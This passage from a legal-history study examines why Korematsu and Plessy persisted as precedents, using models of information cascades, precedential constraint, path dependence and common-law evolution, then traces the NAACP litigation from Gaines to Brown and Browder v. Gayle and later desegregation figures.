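The same day, the Court ruled on the relocation centers in a case brought by Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen whose loyalty the government did not dispute. The army had removed her from Sacramento in May 1942. That July she petitioned for habeas corpus, which requires the government to justify holding a prisoner. She was still in custody in December 1944, by then in Utah. The War Relocation Authority, the civilian agency that ran the centers, had cleared her in August 1943, but before she could go she also had to apply for "indefinite leave" and meet conditions such as having a job offer that the agency had approved. The agency refused leave for places where "community sentiment is unfavorable".

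The government admitted that holding Endo did nothing directly to prevent spying or sabotage, but argued that it had to control resettlement because releasing people into hostile communities might cause disorder. In *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered her unconditional release. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that Roosevelt and Congress had authorised the programme only to prevent spying and sabotage, and that a loyal citizen posed no such risk. Neither the statute nor the executive orders mentioned detention, so he would not read into them a power to detain her because other people disliked her.

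Douglas avoided the constitutional question by relying on the wording of the statute and the orders. He left open whether Congress could have explicitly authorised the detention of loyal citizens. He also wrote that the justices were assuming "that the original evacuation was justified". Endo therefore won without weakening Korematsu.

Fisher goes too far in saying that accepting Endo's loyalty directly challenged the reasoning of the two earlier cases. Those cases relied on the claim that the army had no time to investigate individuals in early 1942, and by 1944 the government had had more than two years to do so. Still, Korematsu lost even though nobody had questioned his loyalty either.

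*Endo* made revisiting *Korematsu* less urgent. In July 1944 the relocation centers still held nearly 80,000 people. After the ruling, those whose loyalty the government conceded could demand their release, so the people with the most sympathetic claims no longer needed a constitutional ruling to get out. The decision also gave the Court's critics something to approve of, since the Court could appear to have tolerated wartime emergency measures and then ended them.

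### Almost forty years without a test case

American federal courts decide actual disputes, so the justices could not overrule Korematsu just because they had come to regret it. They needed a case in which the ruling affected the outcome. Once the wartime programme ended, nobody faced prosecution for disobeying an exclusion order, and Korematsu had already lost in the highest court. Black had also tied his holding to 1942, which made it easy to regard the ruling as belonging to the past.

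According to Fisher, two law-review articles attacked the decisions as early as 1945. Eugene Rostow called the treatment of Japanese Americans "hasty, unnecessary, and mistaken" and warned that the Court's arguments could be used against any other minority. Nanette Dembitz thought that Korematsu would be "an insidious precedent, unless corrected". But the Court could correct it only in a new case, which neither article could provide.

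The Court's rulings on compulsory flag salutes show how much difference a new case can make. As Fisher recounts, the Court upheld the salutes by eight votes to one in 1940. Two years later, three justices from that majority said in a separate case that they had been wrong. Compulsory salutes had continued, so people still had a reason to sue, and in 1943 the Court overruled its 1940 decision by six votes to three.

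The lack of a suitable case does not fully explain the Court's silence on Korematsu, though. The three justices who changed their minds about flag salutes said so in a case about something else, and members of the later Court could have done the same. Fisher is right to blame the Court for ignoring decades of evidence. The Court may have stayed silent partly because some justices still believed in the ruling. Root quotes a scholar's report that Black, in an interview shortly before his death, still maintained that the president and the Court had been right. In 1962 Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote only that a ruling like Hirabayashi "does not necessarily answer" whether a programme is truly constitutional.

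### The sentence that courts kept

Meanwhile, courts used Black's sentence about rigid scrutiny. The U.S. Supreme Court cited *Korematsu* in *Bolling v. Sharpe*, which struck down school segregation in the District of Columbia in May 1954, on the same day as *Brown v. Board of Education*. The justices in *Plessy* had cited the District's segregated schools as evidence that segregation was acceptable.

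The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection binds only the states, so it did not apply in *Bolling*, which arose in the federally controlled District of Columbia. The Court relied instead on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law. The wartime cases were useful because, as the encyclopedia entry *Bolling v. Sharpe 347 U.S. 497 (1954)* explains, the Court had assumed in them, at least for the sake of argument, that due process prohibited arbitrary discrimination by the federal government.

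Warren wrote for a unanimous Court that racial classifications "must be scrutinized with particular care" because they were "constitutionally suspect". His footnote cited the pages containing Korematsu's sentence about rigid scrutiny and Hirabayashi's description of distinctions of ancestry as odious. Both men had lost their cases despite those statements, which helped Black children win their case ten years after Korematsu.

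A court can do this because it can separate a general rule from the way an earlier court applied it. Warren could use Black's rule without defending or condemning the exclusion of Japanese Americans. Condemning it would have been awkward, because four of the justices who joined him had voted to uphold Korematsu's conviction in 1944, and Warren himself had urged the removal when he was attorney general of California.

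In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) the Court quoted Korematsu's phrase "most rigid scrutiny" when it struck down a ban on interracial marriage. The standard became known as strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a racial classification and a close fit between that reason and the means it chose. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995) the majority applied it to federal preferences for minority-owned businesses. This time the justices also criticised the result in Korematsu as a warning that a court could announce rigid scrutiny and still approve an illegitimate racial classification.

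These citations probably helped *Korematsu* keep some standing as a precedent, since lawyers who wanted strict scrutiny had a reason to cite it. But they didn't make it hard to overrule. *Bolling* also relied on other decisions, including *Buchanan v. Warley*, and would have come out the same way without *Korematsu*. Courts could keep strict scrutiny and still reject *Korematsu*'s conclusion that the exclusion order was constitutional.

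### Redress outside the courts

Congress and several presidents did more than the Court to reject the wartime programme. The Non-Detention Act of 1971 barred the federal government from detaining a citizen except under an act of Congress, a limit close to the one Douglas had reached by interpretation in Endo. A later Congress could still pass a law authorising another programme like that of 1942.

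In February 1976 President Gerald Ford proclaimed that the evacuation had been wrong and that Japanese Americans "were and are loyal Americans". Fisher reads the proclamation as an invitation to the Court to reconsider its rulings, but the Court had no case before it in which it could do so.

Congress set up a commission in 1980 to investigate the programme and recommend remedies. In its report, which Fisher dates to December 1982, the commission found that military necessity had not justified Roosevelt's order. It blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership", and wrote that Korematsu "lies overruled in the court of history". That phrase had no legal effect, but its finding on military necessity contradicted the factual assumption Black had relied on. In the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, Congress apologised on behalf of the American people, provided restitution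 and funded public education about the internment. President Ronald Reagan signed the act, calling the internment "a mistake" but declining to judge those who had made it.

Congress could do all this without the Court's help because Korematsu allowed the government to exclude people but did not require it to. Congress could limit the use of that power or apologise for having used it, but it could not remove the Court's statement that the Constitution had permitted the exclusion.

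### Disuse and constant use

Plessy was permissive too. It did not require any state to segregate its railways, and any legislature could have repealed its own law. But southern states went on segregating, and each new dispute gave a court another chance to apply the ruling or build on it. By 1927 later decisions depended on Plessy, and whole school systems operated on the assumption that segregation was lawful. Overruling it would have disrupted both the decisions and the schools.

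Little depended on Korematsu. No government agency needed exclusion orders to do its daily work, and later decisions mostly cited the case for its language about scrutiny. The justices could have overruled it with little disruption, but no case required them to. Segregation, by contrast, harmed people every day, so Plessy's opponents could always find someone with a reason to sue.

Disuse was better for the public than constant use, since nobody was losing a home under Korematsu in 1960, while many children were still in segregated schools. But disuse also made the ruling easy to forget. If a later government had tried to remove another group in an emergency, its lawyers could still have cited Korematsu as a Supreme Court decision that no court had overruled.

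## Models of how a wrong ruling becomes fixed

Plessy lasted because it was constantly used, while Korematsu survived because it fell out of use. Economists and legal theorists have built general models of why wrong decisions persist, and some have argued that bad legal rules can be expected to disappear without anyone planning it. Each model depends on assumptions about judges and litigants, and the two rulings fit some of these assumptions much better than others.

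### Courts that copy one another

An information cascade occurs when it makes sense for people to ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper that one journal has already rejected. A referee at a second journal who hears of the rejection has some reason to reject the paper too, and a third referee who hears of both rejections has more reason still. Each referee sensibly treats the earlier decisions as evidence, but as a result a good paper may never get published.

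Suppose that courts of equal rank, none of which binds the others, face the same legal question one after another. The question has two possible answers, each equally likely to be right at the start. Each court studies the question and forms its own reading, which is right with probability 0.7 whatever the other courts think. It can see earlier courts' rulings but not their readings. It gives the answer that its own reading and the earlier rulings together favour, and follows its own reading when the evidence is balanced.

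The first court has only its own reading of the law, so its ruling reveals that reading. The second court rules the same way if it shares that reading, and otherwise follows its own, since there is then one reading on each side. Its ruling reveals its reading in both cases.

If those two rulings conflict, they cancel out and the third court is in the position of the first. If they agree, the third court will follow them whatever its own reading. One reading gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of an answer, and two agreeing readings give 49 to 9. If the third court's own reading is contrary, the odds return to 7 to 3, so it still thinks the earlier answer 70% likely to be right. The fourth court knows that the third would have followed in any case, so it learns nothing from the third ruling and faces the same choice. The same is true of every later court, so once one answer leads by two decisions,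 further rulings add no information.

To find how often the courts lock in the wrong answer, take them in pairs. Both courts in a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. They split with probability 0.42, and then the next pair starts afresh. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore

0.09 + (0.42 × 0.09) + (0.42² × 0.09) + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.42) = 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.16.

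Now suppose that 25 courts read the law independently and the majority answer wins. The majority is wrong only if at least 13 courts are wrong, which has probability

Σ (from k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(25−k) ≈ 0.017,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k courts go wrong. Exactly 13 wrong readings account for about 1.1 percentage points of this, and 14 for another 0.4. So the same 25 courts are wrong about 2% of the time if they vote independently and about 16% of the time if they decide in sequence. In sequence only three or four of them, on average, act on their own reading before the cascade begins, and the other readings are lost.

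The majority result is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which states that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided they vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. *Courts of Many Minds* (2011) uses the theorem to examine the claim that wide agreement among past or foreign courts is evidence that a legal view is correct. If those courts influenced one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

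The 16% also depends on what undecided courts do. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses the rule in the example, under which an undecided court follows its own reading. In the 1992 model, an undecided court flips a coin, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%, because the second court sometimes follows the first against its own reading and later courts cannot tell when this has happened. The accuracy of each reading matters even more. If each reading were right nine times in ten, only about 1% of cascades would be wrong, so a first court that works harder because others will rely on it can do a lot of good. But the 2021 survey notes that people who can copy others have less reason to gather information themselves.

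Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed from the start that cascades are fragile, because a hundred agreeing decisions may contain no more information than the first two. In the example, one new piece of contrary public evidence, as reliable as a single court's reading, would cut the lead from two to one, and the next court with a contrary reading would follow its own reading. Conformity enforced by punishment, by contrast, gets harder to break as more people conform.

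### Do real courts cascade?

The US federal appeals courts, called circuits, resemble the courts in the example because they read one another's decisions but are free to disagree. In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) modelled such courts as having private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret the law. As decisions accumulate, each court relies more on them and less on its own information. Their real-world example is a law whose basic provision six circuits had upheld before the Supreme Court struck it down. They also explain why a wrong cascade among courts might last despite its fragility. The Supreme Court could break it, but seldom reviews a question on which the lower courts agree.

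The legal scholar Eric Talley argued in the same year that courts rarely meet the conditions for a cascade. Judges publish their reasons, so a later court can see whether an earlier one examined the question closely or went along with others. Appeals reveal more information, because the losing side can point to errors and a higher court can review the record. If courts could see all the earlier readings as well as the outcomes, evidence against a wrong answer would accumulate until it prevailed.

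Partial disclosure may not be enough, though. Suppose each court in the example could also see the private reading of the court just before it. If the first four courts all ruled the same way, every later court would still join them, even if its own reading and the previous court's both pointed the other way. Published reasons also help only if judges read them. Chief Justice Taft relied on Roberts in Gong Lum but misdescribed the guarantee behind it, which he could have checked in the published opinion.

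Gong Lum is the best evidence for a cascade in the segregation cases, since Taft treated the number of earlier decisions as a reason not to reconsider the question. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, has suggested that the old belief that the Constitution allowed segregation may have been a cascade. But a cascade needs judges who would have ruled differently on their own reading, and there is little sign that many existed. If most judges shared the racial views of white society, as Klarman argues, their errors were not independent. Adding more judges would not have helped, because if each of 25 judges has only a 0.3 chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

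After the Supreme Court decided Plessy, lower courts followed it because they had to, whether or not they agreed with it. A cascade could at most explain how state courts came to agree before 1896 and why the justices gave that agreement so much weight.

Korematsu fits the courtroom version badly, because the same justices had decided Hirabayashi a year and a half earlier and were not following a line of independent courts. But they did defer to the army, which they believed was better informed. In the 1992 model, when the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else immediately copies that choice. Copying is reasonable only if the first person really is well informed, and the government had withheld evidence that bore on whether the army was.

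### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

Judges in a cascade follow earlier courts because they think those courts are probably right. A judge bound by precedent must follow even a decision she is sure is wrong, unless she can distinguish it. The philosopher John Horty's reason model defines exactly when she can.

*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, which Horty wrote with Trevor Bench-Capon in 2012, treats precedent as a duty to stay consistent with how earlier courts balanced the reasons. It describes each case by its factors, meaning facts that favour one side. The court gives some of the winner's factors as its reason, and by deciding the case it ranks that reason above all the loser's factors combined. A later court may rule either way unless its decision would reverse a ranking that binds it. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts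 of Precedential Constraint*, gives simple tests for this based on the differences between two cases. A precedent forces the same result if the new case contains every factor in the earlier court's reason and no factor for the losing side that the earlier case lacked.

In a simplified version of Plessy, a country's highest court upholds a law requiring separate railway coaches. Two factors favour the state: the law promises equal coaches, and separation follows local custom. One factor favours the passenger: the state compels people to separate by race. The court gives both of the state's factors as its reason, which ranks {promise of equality, custom} above {compulsion}. Lower courts then hear three disputes about railway waiting rooms.

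| New dispute | Factors for the state | Factors for the passenger | What the lower court may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate waiting rooms, with the same promise and the same custom | Promise of equality, custom | Compulsion | It must uphold the law |
| The same, but the room for Black passengers has no heating | Promise of equality, custom | Compulsion, unequal conditions | It may rule either way |
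| Separate waiting rooms in a town with no custom of separation | Promise of equality | Compulsion | It may rule either way |

A court that rules for the passenger in the unheated room has to include the lack of heating in its reason. If it relied on compulsion alone, it would rank compulsion above the promise and the custom together, which would reverse the precedent. This requirement is a precise form of the rule that a judge may not distinguish a case on a ground that implies the earlier judges were wrong.

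If the court upholds the law despite the missing heating, it creates a new ranking that puts the promise and the custom above compulsion and unequal conditions combined. Courts bound by this decision can no longer use unequal conditions to distinguish Plessy in similar cases. A mistaken precedent can therefore become more restrictive when later courts could distinguish it but do not.

A passenger whose only complaint is compulsion cannot win in any of these courts while the original ranking stands, if the state can point to both the promise and the custom. Passengers could win many cases about cold waiting rooms without changing that ranking. Only a court with the power to overrule could hold that compulsion outweighs both of the state's factors, which is close to what Harlan argued in dissent.

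The model works neatly only if everyone agrees what the factors were, but judges do not write their opinions as lists of factors. The Plessy majority denied that the law stamped Black people as inferior. A later judge who thought that it did might call the stigma a new factor, since the majority had not counted it, and claim to distinguish the case. But the same stigma was present in Homer Plessy's own case, so the distinction would leave almost nothing of the ruling. Whether the judge has distinguished Plessy or in effect overruled it depends on how people describe the original case, which the model does not determine.

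Buchanan fits the model well. The Louisville ordinance interfered with an owner's right to sell his house, a factor absent from Plessy, and the Court relied on it to rule the other way without disturbing Plessy. In Korematsu, the Court claimed to have less choice than it had. The justices had decided in Hirabayashi that the danger of sabotage outweighed the burden of a curfew based on ancestry. Removal from home was a new and heavier burden, so they could have ruled for Korematsu without retracting any part of their 1943 decision. Justice Black nevertheless relied on Hirabayashi as if it answered most of the question.

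### Path dependence

A precedent can also last because changing it has become harder. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) examines how the way a legal system reached its present rules affects the rules it can adopt next, and distinguishes three versions of this idea. In increasing returns, from economics, each step along a path makes it more attractive to continue than to switch. In evolutionary path dependence, from biology, systems develop out of what already exists, often changing little for long periods and rapidly for short ones. In sequencing, from rational choice theory, the order in which people consider options affects which one they end up with.

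Increasing returns can protect a bad rule. Suppose replacing a rule would do 10 units of good, but each later ruling or institution that depends on it adds 1 unit of harm from replacing it. A court that weighs the good against the harm should replace the rule if it has three dependents but keep it if it has fifteen, even though the rule itself is no better. Similarly, Bell writes in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for change depends largely on how "embedded" a legal approach is, meaning how many parts of the law rest on it.

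The example assumes that the harm of the rule stays fixed while the disruption from changing it grows. In the segregation cases both grew, as more school districts built separate schools and more children had to attend them. A court that counted only the disruption would have found Plessy harder to overrule each year. Path dependence explains why judges might hesitate to overrule, but not how they should weigh the disruption against the harm.

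Sequencing fits both rulings. The Supreme Court ruled on segregated trains before it considered segregated schools. If the justices had first heard a direct challenge to segregated schools, with evidence about the schools, they could not have cited Plessy, though given their views they might still have upheld segregation. In the wartime cases, the Court approved the curfew before it considered exclusion, although Gordon Hirabayashi had been convicted on counts covering both. If it had considered exclusion in 1943, it would have had to judge the harsher measure without a recent ruling of its own to rely on.

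Increasing returns, on the other hand, explain very little about Korematsu, because so little else depended on it.

### Do bad rules die out?

In 1977 two American scholars, Paul Rubin and George Priest, separately argued that litigation tends to make the common law more efficient even if judges do not try to. An inefficient rule costs the people it burdens more than it gives the people it favours. Rubin pointed out that parties who expect more disputes under such a rule will keep challenging it, because each one will cost them again. Priest argued that inefficient rules raise the stakes of disputes, which makes the parties less likely to settle. Courts therefore see inefficient rules more often than efficient ones and have more chances to change them.

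Suppose somebody litigates a bad rule in 40% of years and a good rule in 10%, and judges toss a coin to decide whether to keep the rule or replace it with the other. A bad rule then has a 20% chance of being replaced in any year, and a good rule 5%. In the long run, the bad rule will be in force only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of the time, even though the judges know nothing about which rule is better.

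The coin toss is an important assumption. If judges follow precedent strictly, the chance of replacement in each lawsuit is close to zero, and even frequent litigation does little to remove a bad rule. Each failed challenge may even strengthen the rule by adding another decision in its favour. The theory also assumes that the people who suffer from a rule can afford to keep suing. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, objected in 1992 that the rules already in force affect which disputes arise, so judges see a biased sample of cases and could not reliably find efficient rules even if they wanted to.

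People often litigated segregation, as Rubin and Priest would expect, and railways that disliked paying for extra cars had a commercial reason to join them. But for three decades the Supreme Court mostly upheld the segregation laws it reviewed, and some challengers stopped disputing segregation itself. The families it harmed most, whose children had worse schools or none, usually had less money for lawyers than the states they were suing. Efficiency is also a poor measure of what was wrong with Plessy, because a segregation law could be unjust even if its monetary value to its supporters exceeded everyone else's losses.

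Korematsu escapes the theory altogether, because a rule that nobody litigates cannot lose in court.

### Improving a rule by making exceptions

Judges can also change a rule by distinguishing it, which ordinary courts do far more freely than overruling. In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) modelled appeals judges who have policy preferences and find it somewhat burdensome to distinguish earlier decisions. They found that the law improves on average even though each judge pursues a personal agenda, and named this result the Cardozo theorem after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo.

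This can happen in the earlier example, where a landlord may keep the deposit of a tenant who leaves without notice. A judge who favours tenants makes an exception for a building that has burned down. A judge who favours landlords later limits the exception to fires that the tenant did not cause. Both judges may have been helping the side they liked, but the rule now takes account of two relevant facts that the original court ignored. When judges with different views revise a rule in turn, some of their biases cancel out and the added detail remains.

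Overruling may not add any detail to the law. If a landlord-friendly judge adopts one rule and a tenant-friendly judge replaces it with the opposite rule, the law moves from one bias to the other without incorporating any new fact. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005) considered overruling and distinguishing separately in a working paper. They found that precedent converges to efficient rules only under very special circumstances, but improves on average under more plausible ones.

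Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether the law converges, using 461 state appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005. The decisions concerned the economic loss rule in construction disputes, which limits lawsuits for purely financial harm. The law did not settle, and it developed differently in different states. This counts against the idea that litigation steadily pushes the law towards the best rule, particularly since efficiency ought to matter most in commercial fields. It also counts against any claim that early decisions usually lock in, because the courts kept changing course for 35 years. But the finding may not extend to constitutional rulings by the Supreme Court, which bind every court in the country. These disputes had money on both sides and were heard by dozens of state courts.

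The Cardozo theorem depends on judges having different views, and the judges in the segregation cases mostly agreed. Only one justice dissented in Plessy, and none did in Cumming or Gong Lum, so biases that nearly all of them shared had little chance to cancel out. Buchanan protected the sale of houses, and the dictum in McCabe rejected low demand as an excuse for unequal railway cars. These exceptions made the law of segregation more precise, but a state could still require separation by race. Gennaioli and Shleifer's model explains even less about Korematsu, because judges can add exceptions only when new cases arrive.

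## How separate but equal was dismantled

Plessy allowed segregation on condition that states treated both races equally, but for four decades courts rarely enforced that condition. In the 1930s, lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) began asking courts to enforce it. A judge who had to follow Plessy could grant this request, because ordering a state to provide equality did not require questioning segregation. The NAACP concentrated on law schools and graduate schools, where several states offered Black students nothing.

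### Gaines and Sipuel

Missouri's state university admitted only white students to its law school, and the state had no law school for Black students. According to Boggs's *Gaines v. Canada*, Missouri offered instead to arrange and pay for them to study in other states. Lloyd Gaines, a qualified Black applicant, sued. EBSCO's *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* records that the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to two in December 1938. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Missouri had to give Gaines a substantially equal legal education within its own borders, "whether or not other negroes sought the same opportunity". This reasoning decided the case, whereas the Court had reasoned the same way about railway cars in McCabe only in a dictum.

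Missouri could still comply by opening a separate law school. Hughes described separate schools as a method that the Court's decisions had upheld. Ten years later, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma (1948) quoted that passage and added that the U.S. Supreme Court had not held otherwise since.

The Oklahoma case began in January 1946, when Ada Lois Sipuel applied to the University of Oklahoma's law school, the only one the state ran. The university rejected her because she was Black. Oklahoma's courts upheld the rejection because she had never asked the state to set up a separate school for her. In *Sipuel v. Board of Regents of University of Okl* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in a one-page unsigned opinion. Oklahoma had to provide her with a legal education "as soon as it does for applicants of any other group", so it could not make her request a separate school and wait for it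 when white applicants did not have to.

Oklahoma created a separate law school within a week. Wattley (2021), in *'As Soon As' Three Simple Words That Crumbled Graduate School Segregation*, describes the Langston School of Law as three rented rooms in the state Capitol, including a converted storage closet, with a part-time dean and two part-time professors. Sipuel refused to enrol and asked the U.S. Supreme Court to enforce its order. In *Fisher v. Hurst* (1948), the Court refused, saying that her original case had not raised the question of whether a separate law school would be enough. At a trial that May, the deans of several leading law schools testified that Langston was not equal to the university, but the judge found that it was. The state kept Langston open with no students until June 1949, and admitted Sipuel to the university only when it was about to close the school.

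The requirement to act promptly had more effect on other applicants. Six Black students applied to Oklahoma's graduate programmes on the last day of registration for spring 1948, in subjects that included zoology and architectural engineering. The state had no time to create a separate programme in each subject, and a federal court soon ruled for one of the students, George McLaurin. Delaware agreed to admit Black students to courses that its Black college did not offer, and Arkansas opened its graduate and professional schools to them. Wattley argues that states made these changes because they could not afford two complete systems of graduate education. That seems right, since Oklahoma had struggled to set up even one plausible separate law school.

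### Sweatt and McLaurin

Texas put more effort than Oklahoma into providing a separate law school for Black students. After Heman Sweatt applied to the University of Texas Law School in 1946, a state judge found that Texas was denying him equal protection, but gave the state six months to provide a separate school. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, that school had five full-time professors, 23 students and about 16,500 books, while the university's law school had sixteen full-time professors, 850 students and more than 65,000 books.

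In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court compared these numbers but gave more weight to things nobody could count, such as the teachers' reputation, the influence of former students, and the school's traditions and prestige. It also noted that the new school excluded the racial groups that made up 85% of Texas's population, including most of the judges, jurors and lawyers Sweatt would later deal with. Even if Texas had bought more books, the new school would still have lacked a long history, and Sweatt could not have studied alongside white students there as long as it excluded them.

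Chief Justice Fred Vinson rejected the possible argument that the arrangement was even-handed because white students could not attend the Black school either, writing that it "overlooks realities". The majority in Plessy had used a similar argument from symmetry when it imagined a Black legislature passing the same railway law.

George McLaurin, who already had a master's degree, won admission to the University of Oklahoma to study for a doctorate in education. The state legislature then required the university to teach Black students "upon a segregated basis". At first, McLaurin had to sit in an anteroom beside the classroom, use an assigned desk on the library's mezzanine, and eat at a different time from the other students. The university later moved him into the classroom, in a row for Black students, and assigned him separate tables in the library and the cafeteria.

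In *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents for Higher Education* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that making George McLaurin, a Black graduate student, sit apart from his classmates denied him equal protection, even though he had the same teachers, books and rooms and nothing suggested that his seat was a bad one. The Court reasoned that the restrictions hampered his ability to study, exchange views with other students and learn his profession. Chief Justice Vinson added that it made no difference if other students chose to avoid him, because a state's ban on mixing is constitutionally different from a private refusal to mix. The *Plessy* majority had missed this distinction when it treated an end to compulsory separation as "enforced commingling".

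On the reason model of precedent, the NAACP had been winning by showing unequal conditions, a factor missing from Plessy. But in McLaurin's case the unequal condition was the separation itself, which Homer Plessy had also faced. The Court did not overrule Plessy in either of the 1950 cases, and in Sweatt it expressly declined to reconsider the precedent. But its ground for distinguishing Plessy left states almost no lawful way to segregate graduate students.

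Four months later, *Graduate Schools Admit Negroes* (1950) reported that such schools were opening across the South. The legal historian Michael Klarman thinks the two decisions "functionally overruled" Plessy. In *Does the Supreme Court Matter?*, a review of Klarman's book, Lassiter (2005) adds that most states in the upper South and along its northern border slowly complied, while resistance made the rulings nearly worthless in the Deep South.

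### What Brown decided

*Plessy* still governed the schools that most children attended. In *Briggs v. Elliott* (1951), a federal district court in South Carolina called *Plessy* "the leading case on the subject" of school segregation, while acknowledging that it concerned trains. The court also quoted *Cumming*'s closing remark about leaving schools to the states.

*Briggs* became one of four state cases, with others from Kansas, Virginia and Delaware, that the Supreme Court decided together as *Brown v. Board of Education*. By then the older strategy of challenging unequal facilities was becoming less effective, because the states had started to improve their Black schools. The lower courts found that the buildings, courses and teachers' salaries were already equal or were becoming so. Victories won this way could also be temporary. In Delaware, state courts had ordered Black children into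 white schools because those schools were better, but had hinted that the state might get the order changed once it had equalised the schools.

The NAACP therefore argued that segregated schools could never be equal, and in *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* (1954) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed. The justices had heard the case twice, and the second hearing was mainly about what the people who adopted the Fourteenth Amendment had intended. Chief Justice Earl Warren found this history inconclusive, partly because the South had hardly any public schools in 1868. He then reviewed the Court's cases and pointed out that the families in *Cumming* and *Gong Lum* had not challenged the separate but equal doctrine, so he had fewer rulings to contradict.

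Warren wrote that the intangible inequalities recognized in Sweatt and McLaurin counted even more for young children. Separating children by race, he said, gave them a feeling of inferiority that might never be undone. The trial court in Kansas had made a similar finding but had felt obliged to rule against the children. Warren concluded that separate schools were "inherently unequal".

Chief Justice Warren kept the holding in *Brown v. Board of Education* narrow. He wrote that separate but equal had no place "in the field of public education", and rejected any language in *Plessy* that contradicted the finding that segregation harmed Black children. He did not declare *Plessy* overruled or say that it had been wrong in 1896. He also did not discuss trains, parks or racial classifications in general, although he called such classifications suspect in *Bolling v. Sharpe* the same day. He ordered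 no immediate change in any school and asked the lawyers to return to argue about the remedy.

### From schools to golf courses and buses

The Court extended Brown mostly through short unsigned orders. Later in May 1954 it sent a case about a segregated park in Louisville back to be reconsidered in light of the school cases. In 1955 it affirmed a ruling against segregation at Baltimore's public beaches and bathhouses, and it rejected Atlanta's plan to open its municipal golf courses to Black players on a segregated basis. The Court did not explain in these orders why a decision about the importance of schooling and the minds of children should also apply to parks, beaches and golf courses, much as courts had earlier extended separate but equal from trains to schools with little explanation.

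Plessy's holding concerned travel within a state, and these orders did not mention it. The Court had already ended some segregation in travel between states, but on other grounds. In 1946 it struck down segregated seating on interstate buses as a burden on commerce, and in 1950 it held that separate tables in a railway dining car violated a federal statute.

The direct challenge came from Montgomery, Alabama, where most Black residents had been boycotting the city's buses since December 5, 1955. Four Black women, Aurelia Browder, Susie McDonald, Claudette Colvin and Mary Louise Smith, sued to end segregated seating. Nobody disputed that the separate seats were otherwise equal, so the judges could not rule for the women by finding that Black passengers had worse seats.

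In *Browder v. Gayle* (1956), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama ruled two to one for the Black women who had challenged bus segregation in Montgomery. Judge Richard Rives wrote that later decisions had "impliedly, though not explicitly, overruled" *Plessy*, and compared this to the way a new statute can repeal an old one without mentioning it. Judge Seybourn Lynne dissented because he thought *Plessy* was "precisely in point" and that only the Supreme Court could discard it.

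Lynne had a strong argument under the strict rule of vertical precedent, because *Brown* covered only schools. Rives could answer that the Supreme Court had already overruled *Plessy* and he was only recognising it. But if the justices had not meant to go so far, he was disobeying them. They settled the matter in November 1956 by affirming his decision in *Gayle v. Browder*, without an opinion. In *Morrison v. Davis*, a federal appeals court soon treated that ruling as binding and upheld an order against Louisiana's segregation laws for buses and streetcars.

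People give different dates for the end of Plessy. Later justices, who often cite Brown when they overrule other precedents, usually choose 1954. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Browder v. Gayle (1956)* says that Brown "functionally" overturned the doctrine, but credits Gayle, a case about bus segregation, with overturning Plessy itself. 1956 is more accurate as the date when Plessy's holding stopped being law. Brown removed the doctrine from public schools, but until November 1956 a state could still argue that it was allowed to segregate passengers on local journeys. Plessy concerned trains rather than buses, but after Gayle no serious argument remained for treating them differently.

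### Schools after Brown

These rulings changed the law much faster than they changed schools. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1955), usually called Brown II, the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the remedy it had postponed. The NAACP asked for immediate compliance and firm guidelines, but the justices left local federal judges to supervise desegregation "with all deliberate speed". Lassiter reports that the justices feared an order they could not enforce would weaken the Court. In *Florida ex rel. Hawkins v. Board of Control of Florida* (1956), however, the Court held that Brown II's allowance for delay did not apply to a Black applicant to a state law school, and ordered his prompt admission.

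The South had been fairly calm after the first Brown decision. According to Lassiter, organised "massive resistance" fully emerged only after the second. Legislatures in the Deep South, Virginia and Arkansas passed programmes to abandon public schools rather than integrate them, and politicians in Virginia and Arkansas closed some. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to escort Black students into a white school in Little Rock, Arkansas, after mobs and state officials defied a court order. The Supreme Court refused to postpone desegregation because of the violence there. But it also upheld pupil placement laws, which did not mention race and gave local officials enough discretion to keep nearly every school segregated.

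Ten years after Brown, about one in a hundred Black students in the South attended a desegregated school. Lassiter gives these figures, most of which he takes from Klarman:

| Year | Southern Black students in desegregated schools | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1% | Congress passed the Civil Rights Act |
| 1967 | About one-sixth | The federal government could sue school districts and cut off their funds |
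| 1969 | About one-third | In *Green v. New Kent County* (1968), the Supreme Court had required districts to remove segregation "root and branch" |
| 1973 | More than three-quarters | In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* (1971), the Court had approved busing children between neighbourhoods |

These numbers somewhat overstate integration, because they include Black students at mostly Black schools with only a few white pupils. On a stricter measure, the share of Black students in the South who attended majority-white schools still more than doubled in four years, from 19% in 1968 to 45% in 1972.

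### What caused the correction?

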